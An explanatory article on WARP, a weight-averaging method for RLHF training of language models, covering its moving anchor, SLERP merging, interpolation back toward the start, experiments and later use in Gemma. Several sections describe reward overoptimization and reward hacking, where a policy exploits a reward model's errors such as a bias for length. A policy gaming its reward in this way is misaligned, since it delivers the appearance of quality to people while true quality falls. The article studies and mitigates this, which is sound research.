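# WARP: averaging the weights of policies to limit reward overoptimization in RLHF

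## What problem was WARP built to solve?

WARP (Weight Averaged Rewarded Policies) is a method for training language models to give answers that people prefer. Ramé, Ferret and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced it in June 2024. The method averages models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, at three points in the process. It aims to gain more reward for each unit of drift from the starting model.

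### Training on human preferences

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers to produce a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, which is the starting point for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used these steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

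RLHF needs a score to optimize, and people cannot grade every answer that a model produces during training. Developers therefore collect comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. They then train a reward model, typically a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, training minimizes

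−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, which converts a gap between two scores into a probability. A gap of 0 corresponds to a coin toss. A gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a person would prefer the first answer.

In the last step the language model acts as a policy, a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. The policy generates an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The quantity to maximize is

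E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_anchor).

The first term is the expected reward of the policy π. The second penalizes the policy for drifting from a reference model, called the anchor, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average log of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the anchor's, taken over answers drawn from the policy. Suppose training has raised the probability of an answer from the anchor's 1% to 10%. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.3, so with β = 0.1 the penalty lowers that answer's reward by 0.23.

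Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used such a penalty in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), partly to keep the policy in the range where the reward model's scores are valid. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still teaches the same objective, with the SFT model as the usual anchor.

### Reward overoptimization

A reward model is a proxy for what people want, so it is subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Past some point in optimization, the proxy reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers stalls or falls. This is called reward overoptimization, and exploiting the reward model's errors is called reward hacking. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that moderate optimization improved summaries but further optimization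 made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

Human judgments are too expensive for measuring overoptimization in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and held back a tenth for validation. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold score only to check the result. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, explain that the gold model is larger than the proxies to imitate the fact that real human preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture.

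For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a simple curve. Let d be the square root of the KL between the trained policy and the initial one. Then

R(d) = d(a − b log d),

where a and b are fitted coefficients. The curve rises, peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then falls. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak lies at d ≈ 2.7, a KL of about 7.4, and by a KL of about 55 the whole gain has gone. In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peak came later and higher. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies barely beat chance.

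Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may have been better throughout those data, so the proxy gives longer answers higher scores even where extra length no longer helps. Noise alone cannot explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold reward plus independent noise of equal variance, selecting high-scoring answers would still raise the gold reward, by half as much as the proxy reward.

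Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty matters most for WARP. Adding a penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL, but did not measurably improve gold reward at that KL. The penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend heavily on training settings, but it shows that the curve of proxy reward against KL can improve without the curve of gold reward improving.

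They also compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning used far more KL to reach both the improvement and the decline. KL is therefore a poor measure for comparing how hard two different methods have optimized.

How much drift is safe also depends on the preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-model design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Its theory predicts that the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL budget and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 only about doubles that logarithm, so a large increase in data allows little extra drift. The measured peaks closely fitted the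 predicted dependence on data, though for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root. The tests used best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning, so the law has not yet been tested on trained policies.

### The trouble with a fixed anchor

With the SFT model as a permanent anchor, β controls how far the policy moves from it. A large β keeps the policy close to its starting point and leaves much of the available reward unlearned, while a small β can let it drift to where the reward model is unreliable. With a small β, the policy can also lose abilities from pre-training, which researchers call the alignment tax, and its answers can become less varied.

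Ramé and colleagues show the dilemma in training runs on Gemma 7B, an open-weight Google model. The reward levelled off near −0.62 with β = 0.1 and near −0.46 with β = 0.01 (higher is better, and a reward model's zero point is arbitrary). With no penalty, the reward rose sharply, but the KL reached 200, the level at which they halted runs, within about 1,000 of the planned 9,000 steps. They attribute most of that rise to hacking. No single setting of β solves the problem, because the penalty doesn't distinguish drift that improves answers from drift that exploits the reward model.

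Researchers usually compare such runs by plotting KL on the horizontal axis and reward on the vertical one. The SFT model sits at the left edge, where KL is zero, and a training run traces a path from there, usually upward and to the right. The best models are near the top left, with high reward and little drift. A model with reward 0.5 at a KL of 50 is better than one with reward 0.4 at the same KL, or one with reward 0.5 at a KL of 80. But the plot alone can't rank it against a model with reward 0.7 at a KL of 120, which has more reward but also more drift. The models that no other available model beats in this sense form the KL-reward Pareto front, and WARP was built to push that front up and to the left.

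The plots by Gao and colleagues can show both the proxy and the gold reward on the vertical axis, so a reader can see the two diverge. The WARP plots show only the reward that training optimizes, because the WARP experiments had no gold model to compare it with.

### Why weights can be averaged at all

WARP relies on the surprising fact that averaging the weights of neural networks can produce a good network. A network's output depends on its weights in a highly non-linear way, so there is no general reason for the midpoint between two good sets of weights to be good, and often it is useless. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained pairs of image classifiers from the same random weights, with the data in a different order for each. For all but the smallest network, the error along the straight line between the two trained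 sets of weights rose to the level of random guessing.

But when the two copies shared some early training before they split, the error along the line between their weights stayed almost flat. Sharing 3% of the training was enough for one small network, and 20% was enough for a larger one. Frankle and colleagues call two networks linearly mode connected when the highest error along this line is about the same as the average error at its ends.

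Pre-training has a similar effect. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) found no barrier between image models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained weights, but clear barriers between models trained from scratch. The fine-tuned models were also much closer together. On one set of photographs, the distance between two of them was 193, compared with 815 for two trained from scratch. Fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, and both runs stay in the same low-error region, or basin.

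In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of several fine-tuned models and often got a model better than the originals. The averaged model takes no more compute to run than a single one.

Two policies fine-tuned from the same weights may still not merge well, so each pair has to be tested. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned text classifiers from one set of BERT weights, changing only the random seed, and found large loss barriers between some of them. The models fell into clusters that had learned different strategies. On one task, models in one cluster ignored word order, while those in another relied on syntax.

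Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the weights of a fine-tuned model minus the weights it started from. Adding the whole vector to the starting weights restores the fine-tuned model, and adding half of it gives weights midway between the two. Subtracting it can remove a behaviour. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, and cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% with little loss of fluency. Averaging two models fine-tuned from the same starting weights is the same as adding half of each task vector to those weights.

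### From rewarded soups to WARM

In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) applied weight averaging to reinforcement learning to address disagreement over what counts as a good answer. They trained one policy per reward, all from the same starting point, then mixed the weights in whatever proportion a user might want. For news summaries with LLaMA-7B, one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy. Varying the proportion produced a smooth range of compromises, each better than a straight-line trade-off between the two policies' scores.

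The alternative to soups is to train a separate policy for every weighting of the rewards, which takes far more training. The two methods performed similarly on a measure of the area left uncovered by each front, where lower is better. The soups scored 0.367 against 0.340 for the separately trained policies on one summarization dataset, and 1.176 against 1.186 on another. The experiment showed that policies can still work after being averaged following reinforcement learning, but it did not settle whether the rewards were reliable.

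*WARM* (Weight Averaged Reward Models), published by Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues in January 2024, addressed reward hacking. The method fine-tunes several reward models on the same preference data, with the data in different orders and slightly different settings, and then averages their weights. Running several reward models and averaging their scores was already a known defence against hacking, but it takes more computation with every model added. WARM's single averaged model takes no more computation to run than an ordinary reward model.

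Ramé and colleagues also suggest why averaging weights might work better than averaging scores. In a simplified two-layer network, a feature that each run learns with probability p is scaled by p when scores are averaged and by p² when weights are averaged. With weight averaging, a feature found in 90% of runs is therefore scaled by 0.81, while one found in 10% is scaled by 0.01. This mostly removes quirks of a single run, such as memorized labelling mistakes.

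The WARM experiments used a check like the one Gao and colleagues had introduced. Policies were trained to summarize Reddit posts, and a larger reward model that was not used to train them provided a "control" reward. This reward rose and then collapsed as training went on. Averaging more reward models generally raised the peak and delayed the collapse. Using ten models instead of six delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak.

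In the headline result, a policy trained for 3,500 steps against an average of six reward models had a win rate of 79.4% over a policy trained for 3,000 steps against the best single reward model. The judge was the same AI labeller that had supplied the preferences used to train the reward models. The win rate therefore measures how well the policies matched that labeller's preferences, and it reflects human approval only to the extent that the labeller does. Averaging also doesn't remove a fault that all the reward models share. Ramé and colleagues note that if every model rewards length, the average will too.

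Ramé and colleagues conceived WARP as the counterpart to WARM, which improves the reward but leaves policy training unchanged. WARP changes how the policy learns from whatever reward it is given. If the reward model still has a bias toward long answers, WARP can limit the effect of that bias only by changing how far the policy moves during training and by what route.

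## How does WARP work, step by step?

WARP is a loop around ordinary RLHF. Each iteration makes M copies of one starting model, trains each copy with reinforcement learning for T steps, merges the results into a single model, and then moves that model part of the way back to where the iteration began. The next iteration starts from there. Unless they were testing a particular setting, Ramé and colleagues used these values:

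| Setting | Symbol | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel training runs per iteration | M | 2 |
| Training steps per run | T | 9,000 |
| Strength of the KL penalty | β | 0.1 |
| Update rate of the anchor | μ | 0.01 |
| Position of the merge between the two runs | λ | 0.5 |
| Fraction of the merged update that is kept | η | 0.3 |

The five-iteration WARP experiment used shorter runs in later iterations to save computation, with 7,000 training steps per run in the second and third iterations and 5,000 in the last two. With two runs per iteration, the total was 66,000 steps.

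In the first iteration, every copy starts as the SFT model. The copies are trained with the same reward model and on the same prompts, but each gets the prompts in a different order. The difference in order and the randomness of sampling were enough to make the runs diverge.

### Stage 1: an anchor that follows the policy

Each step begins as in ordinary RLHF. The policy answers a batch of 128 prompts, and the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from each answer's reward:

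r_β(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y | x) / π_anchor(y | x)].

A variant of REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient algorithm, then updates the policy's weights in proportion to r_β. WARP adds one line at the end of the step, which moves the anchor 1% of the way towards the policy:

θ_anchor ← (1 − μ) · θ_anchor + μ · θ_policy.

If some weight is 2.00 in the anchor and 3.00 in the policy, its new value in the anchor is 2.01. Repeating this update makes the anchor an exponential moving average (EMA) of the policy's past weights, in which recent steps count most. The anchor starts as a copy of the initial model, and the share of that first copy shrinks by a factor of 0.99 at every step. It reaches one half after about 69 steps. After 1,000 steps it is 0.004%, and after 9,000 it is 0.99^9000, or about 5 × 10⁻⁴⁰. (Ramé and colleagues print μ = 0.1 in one passage, which would cut the half-life to under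 7 steps. Elsewhere they give 0.01 and state that they used it in all their EMA runs up to that point.)

The penalty therefore stops depending on the SFT model early in training. It then measures how far the policy has moved from a moving average of its own weights, which lags roughly a hundred steps behind. In the earlier example, where an answer's probability rose from 1% to 10%, the penalty falls from 0.23 to 0.02 if the moving anchor already gives that answer a probability of 8%.

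The effect is to limit how fast the policy changes, where a fixed anchor limits how far it goes. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, worked out the dynamics for a policy whose reward gradient and sensitivity to its weights change slowly. Under those conditions the gap between policy and anchor settles to a constant while both keep moving. Their equations also give the speed. Let v be the distance that the reward alone would move the policy per step in some direction, and let k be the fraction of the gap that the penalty closes per step. The policy then settles at a speed of

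v · μ / (μ + k).

With μ = 0.01 and an invented k of 0.01, the policy moves at half its unpenalized speed for as long as the gradient lasts, so after 9,000 steps it is about 4,500v from its start. With a fixed anchor, μ is zero, and the policy stops at a distance of v/k, or 100v. Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly, because gradients change and the Adam optimizer, which WARP used, rescales each step. But the formula does predict that halving μ and doubling β have the same effect on speed, and Ramé and colleagues saw similar behavior when they tried μ = 0.005 and β = 0.2. Each change slowed training and marginally improved the KL-reward front.

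One reason Ramé and colleagues give for the moving anchor is that it relaxes the constraint automatically. The policy starts out tied to the SFT model and gradually gains freedom, so nobody has to design a schedule for lowering β. However, a slow drift towards answers that exploit the reward model also incurs little penalty.

Their other reason is that the anchor may be a better model than the SFT model, and sometimes better than the current policy, because averaging a network's weights over recent steps often improves its predictions. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards the anchor's probabilities, so a good anchor acts as a teacher, known elsewhere in machine learning as a "mean teacher". In partial support of this, they found that moving averages of policies trained with an ordinary SFT anchor matched or beat the policies themselves on the KL-reward plot.

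WARP applies its penalty to the whole answer. Zhang and Ba point out that this sequence-level approach penalizes each token for the divergence of all the tokens after it, whereas a token-level approach penalizes each token only for its own. They found the token-level version better for long chains of reasoning. On search tasks, their WARP baseline, which paired an EMA anchor with a sequence-level penalty, did much worse than a standard algorithm. Their preferred anchor also moved more slowly than WARP's, because they applied the same 1% update only every ten steps.

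### Stage 2: merging the runs

The iteration now has M policies that started from the same weights. WARP merges their task vectors, δ¹ = θ¹ − θ_init and δ² = θ² − θ_init. The obvious method is linear interpolation (LERP), which for two runs gives

θ_LERP = θ_init + (1 − λ) · δ¹ + λ · δ².

WARP instead uses spherical linear interpolation (SLERP):

θ_SLERP = θ_init + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ¹ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ²,

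where Ω is the angle between the two task vectors. Ramé and colleagues applied the formula separately to each of Gemma 7B's 28 layers, each with its own angle.

The angles between the task vectors were close to 90°. At 90° and λ = 0.5, SLERP multiplies each task vector by sin 45°, or 0.707. If both vectors have length 1, the merged vector has length √(0.5 + 0.5) = 1. LERP multiplies each by 0.5, so the merged vector has length √(0.25 + 0.25) = 0.707. The LERP model is therefore almost a third closer to the starting point than the models it came from, while the SLERP model is as far away as they are. Ramé and colleagues prove that SLERP preserves length whenever the two task vectors are equally long, and in their runs the lengths nearly matched. In the experiments, SLERP raised the reward but also slightly increased the KL, while LERP mainly lowered the KL.

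At λ = 0.5, both methods weight the two runs equally, so within a layer their merged updates point in the same direction and differ only in length, with SLERP's 1.41 times as long as LERP's. If the angle between the two runs' updates were identical in every layer, stage 3 would produce the same line of models from either merge, and keeping 30% of a SLERP update would be the same as keeping 42% of a LERP one. Ramé and colleagues tried stretching LERP merges in this way. The two methods then performed similarly at low KL, but SLERP still did better at high KL. With two runs, only differences between layers, or noise, could produce such a gap.

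The paper does not derive why a longer vector should earn more reward than either run alone, but a simple decomposition suggests one answer. Suppose each task vector is the sum of a short part common to both runs and a long part specific to its own run, with the two specific parts at right angles. SLERP takes 0.707 of the common part from each run, which makes it about 41% longer than in either, while the specific parts combine to the same length as in one run. If the common part accounts for most of the reward, the merged model can earn more than either run. Merging would also amplify an exploit common to both runs.

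WARP must apply SLERP to task vectors rather than full weights. Fine-tuning changes a large model's weights so little that the angle between two fine-tuned models' full weights is almost 0°. At such small angles, the ratios of sines in the SLERP formula approach LERP's linear coefficients. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that SLERP on the full weights performed much like LERP.

#### Are right angles normal?

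Earlier work on supervised fine-tuning found angles between 40° and 80°. Ramé and colleagues suspect the difference comes from the training data. Supervised runs all imitate the same reference answers, while a policy in reinforcement learning trains on answers it generated itself, so two runs soon have different data. But a right angle is weak evidence that two runs learned different skills, because two random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular.

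Later work supports the basic observation for models trained on separate tasks and then merged. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the task vectors of these models are nearly orthogonal. In *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026), researchers moved the weights of a model trained on one task in the direction learned for another. This made models trained by supervision worse at the first task, but models trained by reinforcement learning stayed stable.

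But merging can still fail. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) tested merging on grade-school mathematics problems, using pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. Every method tried beat the pair's average score when the models had supervised training, but fell below it when they were trained with reinforcement learning. WARP has an easier task than these studies, since its runs share a starting point and usually a reward. Even so, measuring the angle between two task vectors is no substitute for testing the merged model.

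#### More than two runs

SLERP is defined for two vectors. To merge more, Ramé and colleagues merge the first two runs, then merge the result with the third at λ = 1/3, with the fourth at λ = 1/4, and so on. This doesn't quite produce the uniform average they intend, because SLERP interpolates along an arc. With three perpendicular task vectors, the first merge gives weights of 0.707 and 0.707. The second multiplies these by sin 60° and gives the third run a weight of sin 30°, so the final weights are 0.61, 0.61 and 0.50. An even merge of the same length would give each run 0.58, which requires λ ≈ 0.39 at the second merge. With five perpendicular vectors, the first two runs get 0.54 each and the last gets only 0.31.

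The result therefore depends on the order of the runs. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) raises the same concern about sequential SLERP and describes alternatives that merge all the models at once, such as the Karcher mean, a kind of average on a sphere. Ramé and colleagues say their own rule is certainly not optimal, but the scores varied little across five repetitions.

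### Stage 3: moving back towards the start

The merged model has a high reward and a high KL. Linear interpolation towards initialization (LITI) gives up some of both:

θ_η = (1 − η) · θ_init + η · θ_SLERP.

The interpolated model equals the merged model at η = 1 and the model that began the iteration at η = 0. With η = 0.3, a weight that is 0.50 in the starting model and 0.60 in the merged model ends at 0.53. If two runs have perpendicular task vectors, the final model includes each vector scaled by 0.3 × 0.707, or about 0.21.

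The model at η = 0.3 becomes θ_init for the next iteration, and the policies and their anchors all restart from it. Each iteration can be seen as one large training step, with the merged task vector as the direction and η as the learning rate. Ramé and colleagues also tested η = 0.5 as the starting point for the second iteration. It gave better models at high KL, while 0.3 was better below a KL of about 65. They conclude that a small η is better when the budget allows further iterations, and a larger one is better when the budget is nearly used up.

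WARP also considers a geometric rule from earlier work on merging, η = 2 cos Ω / (1 + cos Ω). The rule gives a sensible η of 0.67 when the angle Ω is 60°, but at 90° it gives zero, which would discard the whole update.

After the last iteration, the user varies η between 0 and 1 to get a family of models with different balances of reward and KL. Algorithm 1 interpolates between the final merged model and the original SFT model. Most of the iterative experiments instead replaced the SFT model with the model that the current iteration started from, and a comparison found that the two choices gave similar reward-KL fronts.

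### Why LITI should beat a straight line

Ramé and colleagues argue that, on a plot of reward against KL, the LITI models lie above the straight line from the SFT model to the merged model. At η = 0.3, for example, the LITI model should have at most 30% of the merged model's KL and at least 30% of its reward gain over the SFT model.

The claim about reward is an assumption, based on measurements in which reward was a concave function of η, rising quickly at first and then flattening. WARP offers a proof of the claim about KL in two steps. It first assumes that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the network's outputs are linear in them, so averaging the weights of two models amounts to averaging their predictions. It then uses the convexity of KL, which means that a policy mixing 70% of the SFT model's probabilities with 30% of the merged model's has at most 30% of the merged model's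 KL. WARP uses the same reasoning to argue that LERP reduces KL.

The proof's weak point is that it treats averaging the weights as averaging the predicted probabilities. A language model directly outputs logits, raw scores that a non-linear function then turns into probabilities, so the logits are more likely than the probabilities to be linear in the weights, if either is. *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) extended the logits of two checkpoints along a straight line and got a model that outscored continued training on mathematics and coding tests. This supports the point only indirectly, because it concerns change over training time.

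The paper's measurements are also evidence that LITI does not average the probabilities of whole answers. Expected reward is the sum of each answer's reward times its probability, so averaging those probabilities would make expected reward rise in a straight line with η, but the measured curve was concave.

The KL bound can fail if we average logits instead of probabilities. As an example that is not from the paper, suppose there are only two answers. The SFT model gives them probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and the merged model reverses these. The KL between the two models is 4.50, so the bound at η = 0.8 is 3.60. Averaging the probabilities gives the second answer a probability of 0.794, and the KL is 3.15, which is within the bound. But averaging the logits gives it a probability of 0.940, and the KL is 4.10, which exceeds the bound.

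The conclusion can survive even where this proof fails. In the example, suppose the second answer earns a reward of 1 and the first earns 0. The blended model has 91% of the full KL but 95% of the reward gain, which is still above the line. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, supply the general reason. The policy that best trades reward against KL at penalty strength β gives each answer a probability proportional to

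π_SFT(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

Averaging the log-probabilities of this policy and the SFT model, with weights η and 1 − η, gives the optimal policy for a stronger penalty, β/η. For example, if β = 0.1 and η = 0.3, the result is the policy that ideal training with a penalty of 0.33 would produce. The optimal policies for different penalties form the true Pareto front. This front is concave, so it can't fall below a straight line between two of its points.

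This argument also has gaps. The result is exact for probabilities of whole answers, but blending logits token by token only approximates it. WARP's merged policy is also not optimal for any known β, because it was trained against a moving anchor. Finally, LITI blends weights instead of logits, which takes less compute because only one model has to run. Liu and colleagues tried both on Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, and found that blending weights worked but performed somewhat worse.

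Ramé and colleagues found that, for the Gemma policies, KL was a convex function of η, as the bound requires, but nearly linear. For very small changes in the weights, KL should grow with the square of the change, so keeping 30% of an update would leave only 9% of its KL. The nearly linear curve suggests that the merged policies' weights had changed far too much for this rule to hold, and that most of LITI's advantage over the line came from the concave reward.

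Beating the straight line is also a weak test. An ordinary training run usually gains reward quickly at first and more slowly later, so its path can rise above the line too. No lemma in the paper compares LITI with that path, so the claim that LITI gives more reward than the training runs at the same KL rests entirely on experiments.

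## What did the experiments find, and who has used the method?

Ramé and colleagues tested WARP by training Gemma 7B to be a better conversational agent. They used conversational prompts and recorded reward and KL every 100 steps. The reward model was their largest, so they had no stronger one to serve as a gold reward.

### Reward and KL

The first-stage experiments compared a moving (EMA) anchor with fixed anchors. With a fixed anchor, reward either levelled off or, without a KL penalty, rose while KL grew uncontrollably. The run with the EMA anchor had a better reward-KL front than any of the fixed-anchor runs. The fixed anchor with β = 0.01 did about as well at low KL, so the EMA anchor's advantage appears later in training, when the fixed-anchor run stops gaining reward.

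Next they merged two runs that each had an EMA anchor. After the full 9,000 steps, an equal mix earned the highest reward, more than either original policy. SLERP consistently earned more reward than LERP. Merging more policies raised the reward with SLERP, while with LERP it tended to lower the KL.

In the third stage, the researchers moved the merged model back towards the SFT model in steps, from η = 1 down to 0. The resulting front lay above the paths of both training runs. Longer training improved the front even at low KL, so a developer who wants a policy with little drift does better to train for the full 9,000 steps and then move back than to merge early in training. The front also rose as they merged more policies, up to five, the most they tried.

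In these plots, a merge of two to five runs uses two to five times as many training steps as the single run beside it. Applying LITI to one run is a fairer comparison, because interpolation needs no further training. Ramé and colleagues tried this, and the gain in reward was much smaller than with two merged runs. Averaging four checkpoints of a single run, from steps 6,000, 7,000, 8,000 and 9,000, before applying LITI didn't help either. They suggest that merging needs the diversity of independent runs.

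Much of WARP's improvement depends on a second training run. None of the baselines trained for more than 9,000 steps, and the experiments don't show how much a single policy would have gained from the same extra training.

Greater differences between the runs seemed to help. A merge of one policy trained with a penalty on long answers and one trained without it had a better front than a merge of two ordinary runs.

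Repeating the whole procedure improved the front in each of five iterations, though the gains shrank after the first few. Each iteration reached higher rewards and higher KL. In the test that began the second iteration from both η = 0.3 and η = 0.5, each starting point had two runs. Merging all four runs gave better results than merging either pair, but took twice the compute.

Ramé and colleagues also sampled pairs of answers from the same policy and measured how similar they were. Similarity had a strong positive correlation with KL, both during training and along the LITI path. Policies with lower KL therefore kept more of the SFT model's variety, which matters for creative or exploratory tasks.

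### Preference comparisons

Ramé and colleagues compared their policies with three Mistral models, the largest of which was Mixtral 8x7B, on prompts held out from training, because reward and KL don't show whether anyone would prefer the answers. For each pair of answers, a verdict of "slightly better" scored 0.5 points, "better" scored 1 and "much better" scored 1.5. Losses scored the same amounts as negatives, and ties scored 0. The scores below are averages, and the step counts include both runs of every iteration up to that point.

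| Policy | Training steps | Against Mixtral 8x7B | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mistral 7B v1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, EMA anchor | 9,000 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| WARP, iteration 1 | 18,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| WARP, iteration 2 | 32,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 3 | 46,000 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 4 | 56,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| WARP, iteration 5 | 66,000 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
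| Released Gemma 7B 1.0 | – | −0.08 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| Released Gemma 7B 1.1 | – | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.37 |

A score of 0.18 is a moderate lead. With no ties, it would correspond to winning 59% of comparisons if every winner were rated "better", or 68% if every winner were rated only "slightly better".

The first iteration produced about half of the total gain over plain REINFORCE with an EMA anchor, and the scores stopped rising after the third. The published results have no error margins, so the small differences between the later iterations could be noise. The table is evidence that merging and repeating the procedure help, but not that the moving anchor does, because it includes no run with a fixed anchor.

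Ramé and colleagues don't plainly say who or what gave the verdicts. They say they followed the method used for Google's Gemini 1.5 and cite a paper about using language models as judges, which suggests an automated judge. They also don't give the η or the KL of the compared policies, so a reader can't place these scores on the reward-KL plots.

### Benchmarks

The last test compared the policy from the third iteration with Gemma 7B 1.1, the latest Gemma 7B release at the time. The prompts contained no worked examples.

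| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemma 7B 1.1 | WARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval | Short Python programs | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| BBH | Varied difficult reasoning tasks | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | 56.4 | 57.6 |

The gains are largest in mathematics, which Ramé and colleagues take as a sign of better analytical ability. Some other gains are small. On HumanEval, for example, the gain of 3.1 points amounts to five more solved problems out of 164.

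The main difficulty with the comparison is the baseline, Gemma 7B 1.1, a released model with its own fine-tuning and RLHF. It is neither the SFT model WARP started from nor a policy trained from that model with ordinary RLHF for the same number of steps. Some or all of the gap could therefore come from a better SFT model or longer training.

The missing baselines also matter for WARP's claim to protect abilities from pre-training. Measuring forgetting would require the scores of the SFT model before reinforcement learning. Showing that WARP reduces forgetting would also require the scores of an ordinary RLHF policy with a similar reward. Without these, the table shows that the final model is good at the tasks, but not how much it lost or gained during training.

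### What the method costs

Three iterations took 46,000 policy training steps, about five times as many as a single baseline run. At 128 prompts per step, that is about 5.9 million generated answers, compared with 1.2 million for the baseline. The two runs in each iteration can train at the same time, so with enough hardware three iterations take as long as 23,000 consecutive steps.

Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that WARP requires extra compute and call this "a feature rather than a bug". Developers have long improved models by using more compute in pre-training, while post-training has used little. The researchers argue that WARP lets developers use extra compute to improve alignment as well.

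This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that WARP takes too much compute. It would be stronger with evidence that other uses of the same compute do worse, such as training one policy with an EMA anchor for 46,000 steps, or training five policies and keeping the best. The paper's results suggest another option, which is to merge five runs in a single iteration. That takes 45,000 steps, almost exactly the same as three iterations with two runs each, but the paper doesn't discuss which is the better use of compute.

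### An earlier test of forgetting

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023), published the year before WARP, provides part of the missing evidence on forgetting. It measured forgetting directly by testing the older abilities of OpenLLaMA-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, before and after RLHF. Most of the experiments used a simple form of RLHF that fine-tunes the model on answers selected by best-of-n sampling.

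As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at reading comprehension and at translating French into English. Its common-sense question answering improved at first and then declined.

Lin and colleagues then compared ways to reduce forgetting. One was to average the model's weights from before and after RLHF, which is the same as applying LITI to a single run. Others included stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights, training only a small set of added weights, and training the model to match its earlier predictions. All of them reduced forgetting but also lowered the reward. Averaging gave a better trade-off between the two than nearly all the other methods.

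They separately compared averaging with a KL penalty, using the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO, and reached a similar conclusion. They also tried mixing pre-training data back into training, but this did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks, even with up to four times as much pre-training data as RLHF data.

The study by Lin and colleagues supports WARP's third stage with scores on real tasks, whereas WARP's own plots use KL as a stand-in for forgetting. It doesn't test the moving anchor or the merging of separate runs. Lin and colleagues also found that averaging only the lower layers of the network improved both the reward and the older abilities, so they let the mixing ratio vary between parts of the network and got a better trade-off. WARP uses one η for every layer, so varying η might improve it.

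### Use in Google's Gemma models

The clearest record of WARP in practice is Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024), which covers open-weight models of 2 to 27 billion parameters. Its developers averaged models from several runs of their training pipeline with different settings, citing WARP. They don't mention a moving anchor, SLERP or LITI, so they may have borrowed only the general idea of merging policies.

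Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is more explicit. The developers based Gemma 3's reinforcement learning phase on "improved versions" of WARP, WARM and BOND, a method that trains a policy to imitate best-of-n sampling. The report doesn't explain the improvements.

Gemma 3 scored much higher than its predecessor in Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The 27-billion-parameter version had a preliminary rating of 1338, against 1220 for Gemma 2 at the same size. This doesn't show how much WARP contributed, because the developers also changed the architecture, the pre-training data and the rewards, which now included checks on whether code ran correctly and whether mathematical answers were right. Their published ablations cover the architecture and vision, and none removes WARP.

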